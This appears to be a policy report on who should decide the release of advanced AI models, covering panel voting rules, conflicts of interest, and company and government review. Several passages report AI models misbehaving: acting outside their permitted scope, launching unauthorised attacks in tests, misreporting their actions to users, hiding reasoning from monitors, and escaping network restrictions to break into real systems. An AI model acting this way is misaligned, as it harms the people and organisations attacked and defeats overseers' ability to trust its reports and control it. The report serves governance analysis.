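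A simple majority is a reasonable threshold if all members have independent evidence. If each member is right two times in three, a fourfold change in how bad one error is relative to the other moves the best threshold by only one vote, even on a panel of 60. But the members specialize in subjects as different as cyberattacks and measuring computing power. If only five of them understand a particular danger, a simple majority requires them to persuade 26 others before the panel can issue an alert. A lower threshold would cause more false alarms, but a false alarm takes up some of the AI Office's staff time, while missing a real danger could allow a dangerous model to stay in use.

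Members also depend on the Commission, which appoints them, can renew their terms and pays them for tasks that the AI Office requests. The regulation provides no fee for alerts that members prepare on their own initiative. This gives them less reason to look for risks that the Commission has not asked about, though it should not make them favour a developer. The panel has still taken up difficult subjects. On 9 October 2026 it held a special meeting on incidents in which developers lost control of models.

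### The dispute over the UN's panel

In February 2026, the UN General Assembly appointed a separate scientific panel of 40 experts, which writes reports for governments and has no say over releases. The argument about its independence still concerns the same choices. Secretary-General António Guterres told reporters when he proposed the members that they would serve independently of any government, company or institution, according to a UN transcript. But in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at large US technology companies. The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks* names one of them, Google DeepMind executive Joelle Barral, whom the EU's rules would exclude.

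Governments can have interests too. When the UN General Assembly appointed the panel, Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest over an expert Russia had nominated, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

The UN Scientific Panel on AI published a preliminary report in July 2026. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) object that the report names the panel's donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) without stating how much each gave or on what conditions. They also found no declarations of members' individual interests. They do not treat these omissions as evidence of capture. They want the panel to publish full declarations and set up a permanent committee with rules on recusal, and donors to pay into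 a common fund. Virginia Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel.

In September, Ahmed (2026) reported close ties between the panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, under the headline *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*. Before these criticisms, the UN had stated in its *FAQ* that members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose every financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict, and that the panel's findings are not subject to UN review. The rule against review answers the worry about UN officials editing the findings, but the FAQ does not commit the UN to publishing the disclosures, which is what Tucker and colleagues asked for.

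Disclosure can have some effect even when it is confidential. Tucker and colleagues note that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) keeps individual disclosures confidential and has a standing committee review them, while the European Medicines Agency publishes disclosures in a searchable database. The IPCC (2024) applies its conflict-of-interest rules to its leaders and to the authors responsible for the content of its reports. A confidential review can protect members' privacy and still lead to a recusal, but outsiders have to trust the reviewers.

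Another design would limit industry experts to working groups. The Oxford *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* recommends a main committee whose members have no direct ties to industry or government. Each working group could include up to three experts with industry ties. The FDA similarly hears experts with conflicts of interest without giving them a vote, but working group members would have more influence because they would help write the reports.

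The influence of the panel's four industry employees depends on how the panel reaches its conclusions. At the July briefing, according to an automatic transcript from the UN, co-chair Maria Ressa described the report as the minimum on which all 40 members agreed. If a warning needs everyone's agreement, any one member could weaken it, whereas four votes out of 40 would seldom change the result under a simple majority. Nobody has shown that industry members weakened this report. Requiring consensus favours the developer when the panel is deciding whether to issue a warning, and favours caution only when consensus is a condition for release.

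### Independent members who rely on the developer's evidence

A panel with no ties to the developer may still have to rely on the developer's evidence. Tucker and colleagues point out that the UN report warns about developers assessing their own systems, but bases many of its claims about AI capabilities on evidence from developers or people close to them. In the earlier example of a selective file, even a unanimous vote by impartial experts could not raise the probability of safety above 70%.

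If at least a third of the EU panel's members agree, the member leading a task can ask the AI Office to have the Commission request documents from a developer. The AI Office can refuse if it considers the request unnecessary or disproportionate. Only the lead member and up to two colleagues may see what the developer sends. If the panel later votes on an alert based on those documents, the other 57 members will have to rely on what these three can tell them, so a vote of 40 to 20 may provide little more evidence than the judgement of three people.

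In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) propose a rule for evidence that is too dangerous to publish in research at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The paper does not cover release decisions. Where possible, researchers would publish everything needed to repeat a safety test. If publication would be dangerous, they would show the material in confidence to a review panel or approved auditors. If they could not do that either, they could still describe the test, but not use it to argue that a model is safe enough to release.

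A release panel could adopt the same rule by giving no weight to a safety claim whose evidence its members or their auditors cannot examine. The panel would lose some true information, since a developer may have good reasons for secrecy, but the developer would have a reason to share its evidence whoever sits on the panel.

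## Who decides the release of advanced AI systems now

The companies that develop the most advanced AI models mostly decide for themselves when to release them, based largely on evidence they have produced themselves. Some have internal groups that work much like a release panel. Governments and outside researchers test some models before release, but they seldom have the power to stop one.

### OpenAI's advisory group and board committee

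A new OpenAI model needs a safety review each time it moves to a new stage. Researchers first train and test it in closed computer environments, then employees use it for their work, and finally people outside the company get access. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), decisions at these stages "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, and overseen by a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

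OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, defines the advisory group's role more clearly. The group receives a report on each covered model's abilities and judges whether the model has crossed a danger threshold, for example in its ability to help someone make a biological weapon. If it has, the group also judges whether OpenAI's safeguards are good enough. It can then recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose stronger ones or a more restricted release.

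These options resemble an ordinal ballot, but none of them is a plain refusal. A member who thinks no available safeguard would be enough can only ask for one that nobody knows how to build. The framework also calls for the group's recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while reducing the risk.

OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, so the group's recommendation is not binding. The framework doesn't specify how many members must agree before the group recommends release.

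The group's members work for the developer. *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* cites a company spokesperson as saying that the group's leaders serve rotating one-year terms. Rotation brings in fresh judgement, but a chair who expects to return to a product team may hesitate to delay that team's work. Members who own shares also have a financial stake, because OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public in September 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

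The board committee is further from daily business. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that the committee would become an independent oversight committee chaired by Zico Kolter. When the attorneys general of California and Delaware later allowed OpenAI to restructure, they obtained a promise about directors' safety decisions. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), directors must consider only the company's mission in these decisions, not stockholders' financial interests. A director can follow this rule by ignoring profit when she decides how much doubt about safety would make her vote against a release. It is harder to keep an interest from affecting how she reads the evidence, as shown by the auditors who believed their own slanted judgements.

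OpenAI has also changed who prepares the evidence. In August 2026 it dissolved its Preparedness team, which had monitored catastrophic risks, and gave the work to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). That month it said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, as Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported. The 2025 version may therefore no longer accurately describe how the advisory group works.

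OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company complies with laws in California and the European Union. It covers risks such as a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or to a billion dollars of damage in a single incident. OpenAI sorts models into risk tiers partly by their test scores, but makes the final determination by a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. The company may consult outside experts but does not have to.

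According to the same document, OpenAI has sometimes, as a precaution, treated a model as having crossed a danger threshold because it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. The engineers who worried about *Columbia*'s wing, by contrast, had to show that the shuttle was unsafe.

### Anthropic's executives and its trust

Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July, the company's experts draft a Risk Report and collect criticism from colleagues. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member who oversees the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to release. The policy does not provide for a disagreement between them. After deciding, they send the report, the criticism and their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

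The Trust is the part of this arrangement that most resembles a panel without ties. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust* quotes Anthropic's original description of five trustees who would be insulated from any financial interest in the company. They were to elect a majority of the board within four years. According to Anthropic (2026), the Trust also gained the power in April 2026 to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers.

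A report needs approval from both the board and the Trust only if the decision to go ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that a model adds little to the danger that other companies' models already create. In that case the chief executive, the officer, the board and the Trust can each block the plan, much as under a unanimity rule with four voters. But Anthropic itself judges whether its case depends on this argument.

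There is good reason to be stricter about the argument that a release adds little risk beyond what existing systems already pose, because every developer can use it at once, and each release then makes the next one easier to defend. OpenAI's framework lets the company relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must announce the change, remain more protective than the rival and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk, but the framework does not require the board's approval.

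Anthropic must get an outside review when a report covers a "highly capable" model and omits information that a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. Any one of the four parties can declare that too much is missing, so a single vote is enough to meet that condition. The capability condition is much harder to meet. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, probably because AI is doing the research. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, calls this "a very high bar".

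The reviewers face stricter conflict rules than the people who make the decision. Neither the reviewing organisation nor its individual reviewers may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the individuals may not have close personal relationships with its staff. Anthropic also wants reviewers with reasons to be candid. Its example of an unsuitable reviewer is a team whose revenue, reputation and success depend "entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies. A team that earned most, but not all, of its income from AI companies would not fit that description, though Anthropic could still reject it for lacking independence.

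A bigger weakness is that the outside reviewers' comments may arrive when the model is already in use, so the reviewers can embarrass the company over a bad decision more easily than they can prevent it. The board and the Trust normally receive the report after the two executives have approved it. Anthropic sends it to the reviewers within a week of that and asks for public comments within 30 days. Anthropic says it will try to complete outside reviews earlier. It publishes Risk Reports every three to six months rather than with each model, although it must publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable one.

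Employees are another check. At least 200 receive each final report unredacted, and staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously. These employees may know the models better than any outsider, but most also have a stake in the company's success.

### Thresholds that are not vote counts

Nine developers, including Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, have safety policies that contain capability thresholds, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as being able to help a novice make a chemical weapon, at which a developer's policy calls for stronger protections. It fixes in advance what evidence is enough to change the decision, roughly as a k-rule fixes how many votes are enough. It does not determine who judges whether a model has reached that level, or how many of them must agree.

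In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Anthropic's current policy relies less on fixed levels and more on written arguments that a model is safe enough. Assessors' interests matter more when the evidence leaves more to their judgement.

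OpenAI and Microsoft once planned an independent panel. In October 2025 they agreed that outside experts would verify any claim by OpenAI to have built artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of the work people do. Such a claim mattered to their contract. Verifying such a claim is a different task from judging whether a model is safe to release.

### What governments review

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 in June 2026. It directed a group led by the National Security Agency to design a voluntary process in which developers give the government access to their models for up to 30 days before release. De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, explains in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) that an executive order cannot create new mandatory rules unless a law authorizes them.

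The government finished the framework by the beginning of August but has kept it confidential. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, outsiders don't know what standards it contains, and neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or disclose who took part. The public has not seen any rule for turning the reviewers' findings into a decision.

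De Mooy proposes that each review end in one of five outcomes: release, release with conditions, limited deployment, a delay of fixed length to gather evidence, or a restriction under a named law. This set of options is close to an ordinal ballot. Officials would have to give written reasons, so developers and the public could see which option the reviewers had chosen and why.

She also wants models to be released by default if the review runs out of time. This would stop officials from holding a model indefinitely without a legal basis, but an unfinished review would then count as an approval. In the earlier example, where a safe release gains 1 and an unsafe one loses 20, releasing without further evidence is better than refusing only if the chance that the product is unsafe is below 1 in 21. A default to release therefore suits models that are very probably safe, but a short extension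 would be a better default for a model that has already alarmed its testers.

In Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026), Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, supports clear regulation but complains that it is hard to build a business around "a moving target". The AI founder Siméon Campos warns in the same article that developers could train their models to do well on whatever tests the rules specify.

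The government may also lean towards release. CBS News reports that Trump called off an earlier signing of the order because he did not want to slow innovation, and that the White House wants the United States to stay ahead of China in AI. Officials with these aims could accept weaker evidence of safety even if they own no shares in OpenAI.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, publishes more of what it finds. It tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on simulated hacking tasks before release. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, the model carried out an unauthorised attack through a software supplier in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was outside its permitted scope and then did it anyway. The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards,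 and the model may have realised it was in a simulation, so the figures do not measure how often it would attack real systems.

California's SB 53 leaves the release decision with the developer. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that the law lets companies design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies check their claims. This can give a later decision maker better evidence. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. The EU's scientific panel can send an alert about a model but does not vote on its release.

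### Choices between release and refusal

In 2026, developers and governments have repeatedly chosen something between full release and refusal. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release, but its employees kept using it. By August, they were using Mythos 5 and a stronger system called Model 2 "heavily" for programming, autonomous tasks and producing data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026). Anthropic said it had no plans to release Model 2, which it described as one of many exploratory versions it routinely trains.

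Using a model only inside the company limits who can misuse it, but does not protect against a model that itself behaves badly. It can also give such a model access to the company's code and to the training of its successors. For that risk, internal use is a form of release, and the company's executives decide on it on their own.

The decision to release GPT-5.6 was less clearly the developer's own. OpenAI first offered the model to a restricted group for two weeks in the summer of 2026. According to De Mooy, this happened while the federal review operated informally, without a legal basis, and relied on government pressure and the companies' apparent judgement that resisting would be worse for them than complying. Nobody published the criteria for the restriction or for ending it. By early August about 100 organisations had access through an approved list, and the criteria for joining it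 were also unpublished. Outsiders cannot tell what the two weeks were meant to test, although a staged release should produce evidence for the next decision.

During the same period, the government used an export control order to shut down Anthropic's most advanced models for 19 days. Customers had no warning and no defined way to get the service back. The order was a binding decision by someone other than the developer, and it shows that the government can act forcefully, though not that it can do so predictably.

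OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, went through a longer process. In August, OpenAI slowed its release because the company could not rule out that Astra had reached a "critical" level of hacking ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). At that level, a model with the right tools could find unknown flaws in well-defended systems and exploit them without human help. OpenAI submitted Astra for the federal review. At the start of September, the company announced that Astra had reached the critical level and that it would still release the model broadly, but would at first limit access to its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers.

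OpenAI fully released some of the model's abilities and tested others with a few users. A ballot that offered only refusal, limited testing or full release for the whole model would not have allowed this. Dividing a release this way works only as well as the safeguards that keep other users from the restricted abilities.

Anthropic reached a different conclusion about its own models that August, saying that a pause on the most capable ones was unnecessary if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. The two companies were judging different models, so we can't tell from this which has the higher threshold of doubt.

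At the end of September, OpenAI cancelled its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The evidence came from OpenAI's own tests. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reported that the model sometimes continued with a task without asking for permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe and gave users inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had also improved in one respect, as it was less likely to give up on hard tasks. OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against the risk that the model would exceed its instructions.

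A captured decision maker, in the sense used earlier, would never have cancelled the launch. OpenAI's decision is good evidence that strong enough warnings can stop a release there, even when the company is preparing to sell shares. It is much weaker evidence of how the company treats milder warnings, where a lean toward release would affect the decision.

Most outside experts welcomed OpenAI's decision to hold back Astra 6.1 but not the way the company reached it. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (2026), the journalist Jasper Jackson calls the decision "seemingly unilateral" and argues that a private company should not be responsible for such choices. Fazl Barez of Oxford University, quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, asked for independent oversight and a way to find out how the company had decided. Andrea Baronchelli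 of City St George's, University of London, agreed with holding the model back but noted that the published information did not show how likely it was to cause harm. Without that information, outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI made the right decision.

Someone must also decide when to stop training a model. On 20 September, a different OpenAI model got onto the internet during training, from an environment the company had designed to be offline. A monitoring system raised an alarm after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. It then suspended training and some other work on its most powerful models until it had added precautions.

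### What outside tests have changed

Developers often point to outside tests as a check on their judgement. In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, Stephen Casper and colleagues looked for signs that companies act on these tests. They collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, universities and other organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 findings, of which 211 described a possible safety hazard in an identifiable model or company.

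The researchers judged 179 of the findings to be significant risks. For 154 of those (86%), they found no public record of a specific and proportionate response that the company attributed to the finding, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 hazards in some form, but only one case led to binding action.

Companies may not have ignored all of the warnings counted in the 86%. A company may fix a problem without announcing it, especially if announcing it would help attackers, or may credit its own staff for a fix that an outside report prompted. The study also counts responses to individual findings, and a finding can influence a release decision without leading to a specific repair. Still, few companies publicised their responses, although any company that wants credit for listening has good reason to do so.

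Part of the explanation may be that an AI company can release a model without responding to a critical evaluation of it. When an FDA committee votes, by contrast, the agency must still approve or reject the drug, and anyone can compare its decision with the vote. Casper and colleagues compare AI evaluators with oversight bodies in industries such as food, medicine and transport, and recommend formal procedures for giving evaluators access, responding to their findings, fixing the problems and checking the fixes.

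The UK institute's work shows the same gap. By August, the institute had documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during hacking tests, including attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into a public software project. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that most involved Mythos 5 and two involved GPT-5.6 Sol. These findings from a government laboratory are detailed and worrying, but no published rule links any number of such actions to a decision to withhold a model.

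### Doubts inside the companies

On 24 November 2026, the news site Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted their companies could safely release their strongest unreleased models. The report drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal discussions. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, staff were debating whether to restrict future models to internal use and whether to keep training new ones. Some thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted training to stop.

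An Anthropic spokesperson said that a model is not safe just because it stays inside the company, and that Anthropic might delay or withhold models even if doing so hurt the company. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that Anthropic delayed the first phase of training for a recent model to strengthen its security. Some employees nonetheless feared that executives would put profit before safety. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* notes that the Axios report included no response from executives to that charge.

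Two dozen anonymous sources cannot establish what most employees think, and people with doubts have more reason to talk to a reporter. But the report gives reason not to assume that everyone on a developer's payroll leans towards release. Anthropic's shares already trade publicly, so any employees who hold them could lose money by raising an alarm. Some may also know about dangers that outsiders have not seen, which could give them a higher threshold of doubt than their executives.

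The employees told Axios that some internal models hide their reasoning or produce misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. If so, a model can distort the evidence about its own safety, and the same evidence could mislead the advisory group, the board and an outside panel.

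## Whether a vote can govern the release of advanced AI

A panel vote would let someone other than the developer's executives decide how much doubt about safety is acceptable. In October 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the world "should accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits and people's freedom to use it. Austin (2026) objects in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that nobody elected Altman to make that choice, and cites a poll in which 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation of AI and 63% favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction to allow time for safeguards. Many people would apparently accept less doubt than the companies do, though the poll does not show that they want an expert panel to decide how much is acceptable.

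A voting rule is also harder to bend if it is set before the case arises. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of stock exchanges, which decide in advance what price movement will stop trading, so that nobody has to decide in a panic. If a company had to announce how many votes a release requires before anyone knew what its next model could do, its executives could not lower that number for a launch they badly wanted.

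The company could publish the count without publishing the dangerous details behind it. De Mooy points out that US export controls have long worked this way, with limits such as encryption key length made public and the methods of assessment kept secret. Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to record who made each important decision and whether anyone challenged it beforehand. They think the most informative number is how many decisions changed after a challenge, so even a distinguished panel would score zero if it had never changed a decision.

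### Proposals for AI release panels

Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, set out the voting rules an AI company could choose from. A board could require more than half of the votes, or a larger share such as 67% or 100%. It could count that share among all its members or only among those present. On a board of nine with seven present, a simple majority is five votes if all members count and four if only those present do. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier warn that too high a threshold could leave the board unable to make decisions and so bias it towards inaction. If the board fails to decide, a model is held back only if its release requires the board's approval.

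Schuett and colleagues also say that members with a conflict of interest must abstain. If every member has a tie to the developer, nobody is left to vote.

A company can make an outside board's decisions binding by contract, but if it ignores them, it faces at worst a claim for breach of contract. The contract could also let the company's directors override a decision by the same majority the board reached. A board without binding powers can still embarrass the company. In 2022, nine of the eleven members of an ethics board at Axon, which makes tasers, resigned after the company announced a plan for taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them.

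Other proposals would require a regulator's approval, as with new drugs. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell concluded that simply copying drug approval would suit advanced AI poorly, because the product is hard to define, nobody can reliably estimate the odds of harm, and harms may spread from one user to others. *Certified Safe* (2024) takes aircraft certification as its main model instead. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) expect US courts to accept approval rules for AI releases only if Congress gives an agency new powers, and they worry that the agency's procedures would be too slow to keep up with AI.

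Leaders of some AI developers now support such a gate. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that the government block or reverse the release of models that fail safety tests. On 30 November he again asked Congress to regulate AI. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that his proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic.

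Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind prefers an industry-funded standards body under government oversight. According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, most members of the body's expert board would be independent, and developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Later, a model would have to pass the body's tests to enter the US market. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies have since begun planning such a body without government oversight and hope to launch it by early 2027.

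In all of these plans, the bar is a test standard rather than a number of votes. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) does propose a vote, for use if the US government takes over development of the most advanced AI. A board of technical experts would have to approve each major step by a supermajority, which on a panel of nine could mean six, seven or eight votes.

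### A two-thirds vote can hide a 20% risk

Suppose a catastrophe would be so bad that the decision maker refuses any release with more than a 1% chance of causing one, which corresponds to an $H/B$ of 99. On a panel of nine, six members put the chance at 0.1% and three put it at 20%. If each member applies her limit to their own estimate, release gets six votes and passes a two-thirds rule. The count would be the same if the three had put the chance at 1.1%.

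Asking for probabilities instead of votes preserves this information, but somebody then has to combine nine numbers into one. The simple average is 6.7%. Another common method converts each probability to odds, averages the logarithms and converts back:

$$\frac{6\ln(0.001/0.999)+3\ln(0.2/0.8)}{9}\approx-5.07,$$

which corresponds to a probability of 0.6%. With a limit of 1%, the choice of method decides whether the model goes out.

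| Method | Result | Decision with a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds vote | 6 to 3 for release | Release |
| Median estimate | 0.1% | Release |
| Average of log-odds | 0.6% | Release |
| Simple average | 6.7% | Refuse |
| Adding up independent evidence | 0.015% | Release |

The best way to combine the members' estimates depends on why they disagree. If one group has understood the model and the other has not, and each member is equally likely to be someone who has, the chance of catastrophe is the simple average of their estimates. If all nine have made random errors around the same true figure, and are as likely to double the odds as to halve them, the average of the log-odds is a better estimate. The last row assumes that everyone started at 1% and then saw separate evidence. That evidence should accumulate, and both averages understate how much of it favours safety.

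For catastrophic risks, one advantage of the simple average is that members who want release can't lower it much. Suppose the limit is 1%, and five of nine members estimate the risk at 0.1% while four estimate it at 20%. Averaging the log-odds gives 1.2%, just above the limit. If one of the five favors the developer and says one in a billion instead, the result falls to 0.25% and the model is released. The same change moves the simple average only from 8.94% to 8.93%. But the simple average in effect gives every member a veto, because a single estimate above 9% puts the average of nine over the 1% limit.

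A decision maker would like to give more weight to members with good judgement, but catastrophes are too rare to show which members have it. If all releases were equally risky, ten without a catastrophe would favour a risk estimate of 0.1% per release over one of 20% by about nine to one. It would take about 240 such releases to favour 0.1% over 1% as strongly. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports the views of 166 experts, who generally agreed that reliable methods for estimating AI risks are lacking. They also thought that companies might underestimate risks, deliberately or not, to stay below a limit.

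Estimates are still useful as a warning. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that a separate team estimate the chance of each bad outcome before the board votes, so that the people who judge the risk are not the ones who decide whether to accept it. A panel could also ask members for forecasts that can soon be checked, such as whether outside testers will break a safeguard within a month. If any member put the chance of catastrophe above, say, 10%, the panel could postpone the release until an outside team had examined that member's reasons. In the example, this would delay a model that had won the vote, and the three worried members would have to show what the other six had missed.

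### Developers can submit a model again

In the nine-member example, a six-vote rule releases 4.2% of unsafe products. If a developer could take an unsafe model to five panels in turn, each with new and independent evidence, the chance that at least one would approve it is

$$1-(1-0.042)^5\approx19\%.$$

Repeated attempts also help safe models. Only 65% of them pass the first vote, but 99.5% pass within five. A decision maker who thought a false release and a false hold equally bad would welcome repeated attempts. For one who thinks a false release is four times as bad, however, they raise the average loss from 0.26 to 0.39.

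She does not have to ban second attempts. If every vote after the first requires seven members instead of six, five attempts release 7.4% of unsafe models and hold back 5.3% of safe ones. Her average loss is then 0.17, lower than with a single vote, because each new panel adds evidence. (This leaves out the cost of delay.)

A more systematic rule counts the votes from earlier attempts. Six votes out of nine is a margin of three, so the panel could require a margin of three across all the votes it has ever cast on the model. A model that failed by three votes to six would then need a margin of six at its next attempt, which on a panel of nine means eight votes. An unsafe model would eventually pass without the carry-over if the developer kept trying, but with it the chance of ever passing is at most $(1/2)^3$, or 12.5%. This is because each vote on an unsafe model is twice as likely to lower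 the running margin as to raise it. A safe model will still pass eventually.

Real developers change a model between attempts, which makes old votes harder to use. The developer may have fixed the danger, or it may have trained the model to do well on the tests the panel used last time. A panel can ask what has changed and why that should make the model safer, then run tests the developer has not seen. It also needs a rule for when a model counts as new, which is the problem of defining the product that Carpenter and Ezell raised. Without such a rule, a developer could resubmit a rejected model under a new name.

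### What a release vote does not cover

Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and security tests got around network restrictions and broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without a person directing the individual steps. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and eventually found four incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. All of these incidents happened during training or testing, so a panel that voted only on public releases would not have had a vote on any of them.

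Panels could vote earlier. Hastings-Woodhouse's board would vote before training, after the main phase of training, before employees use the model, and before the model gets access to more systems. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that companies at first notify the government of large training runs, and later have to show that a run is acceptably safe before starting it.

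More votes also mean more chances to stop a safe model. If a model needs six of nine votes at each of four stages, and the members have fresh evidence each time, 82% of safe models fail at least one stage. Requiring only a simple majority at each stage would stop 47% of safe models and let fewer than one in 2,000 unsafe models through all four. However, a model that is dangerous inside the company could do damage after passing only some of the stages. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests simple majorities for lower-risk decisions that are easy to reverse, and supermajorities for steps such as internal use.

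Earlier votes do not restrain rival developers. Li Jia reports for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn (2026) that the body planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic is not expected to cover Meta or many developers of open models in its first round of evaluations. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, rejects common safety standards and thinks each company should be responsible for its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Hassabis wants his rules to apply to models from every country, but TechCentral notes that he does not explain how a US body would make Chinese developers submit theirs.

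When several developers can each release a similar model, the most optimistic one decides for everyone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg called this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). It arises even if all the developers want what is best for the world. Suppose five developers have models that are too dangerous to release, and each has an independent 10% chance of misjudging its own as safe. If they decide separately, they are in effect a panel of five on which one vote is enough for release, and the chance that at least one releases is $1-0.9^5$, or 41%. If all five instead followed the majority's judgement, the chance of a release would be 0.9%.

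Bostrom and his co-authors suggest that people in this position should share their evidence, defer to a group decision, or consider what it means that the others have not acted. The last suggestion uses the same reasoning as a pivotal voter. Suppose a developer has evidence that a type of model is safe, but four rivals have held back because equally good evidence suggested it was unsafe. The odds that it is safe are then 1 to 8. The inference is weaker if the rivals may have held back for commercial reasons.

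A panel at one company can therefore do only a little about the curse. Even if it never made a mistake, it would only reduce the risk from 41% to 34%, because the other four developers could still release. It can do more by sharing its evidence with them, since a developer that learns why a rival refused is less likely to release by mistake. It can also treat a rival's refusal as evidence when it votes. A panel that covered four of the five developers without error would reduce the risk to 10%, so a shared panel with a mediocre voting rule may prevent more harm than a single company's panel with an excellent rule.

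### Finding experts without ties

Nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, and companies own nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power, according to *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026). The remaining 30% include more than enough people to fill a panel, but many of them have never worked with the most advanced models. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts, most of whom had not heard of basic concepts in the study of catastrophic risk. Those who knew the concepts tended to see more danger, so choosing members for this knowledge may also favor people who lean against release.

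Inexperience can make a panel much less accurate. Nine members who are each right 60% of the time, with independent evidence, reach the right majority decision 73% of the time. One insider who is right 80% of the time does better alone, and it would take 17 of the less accurate members to match her. This assumes that she is honest, and the nine are far better if the developer has captured her.

Experts from rival firms know the current methods best. They might want to delay a competitor, but the competitor's experts may soon judge their own model, so both sides have a reason to be lenient. In the FDA data, members with ties to a competitor were, if anything, slightly more favourable to the product, which is weak evidence of leniency. Developers would also hesitate to show a rival's employee how their models work. Such experts are therefore more useful as witnesses without a vote.

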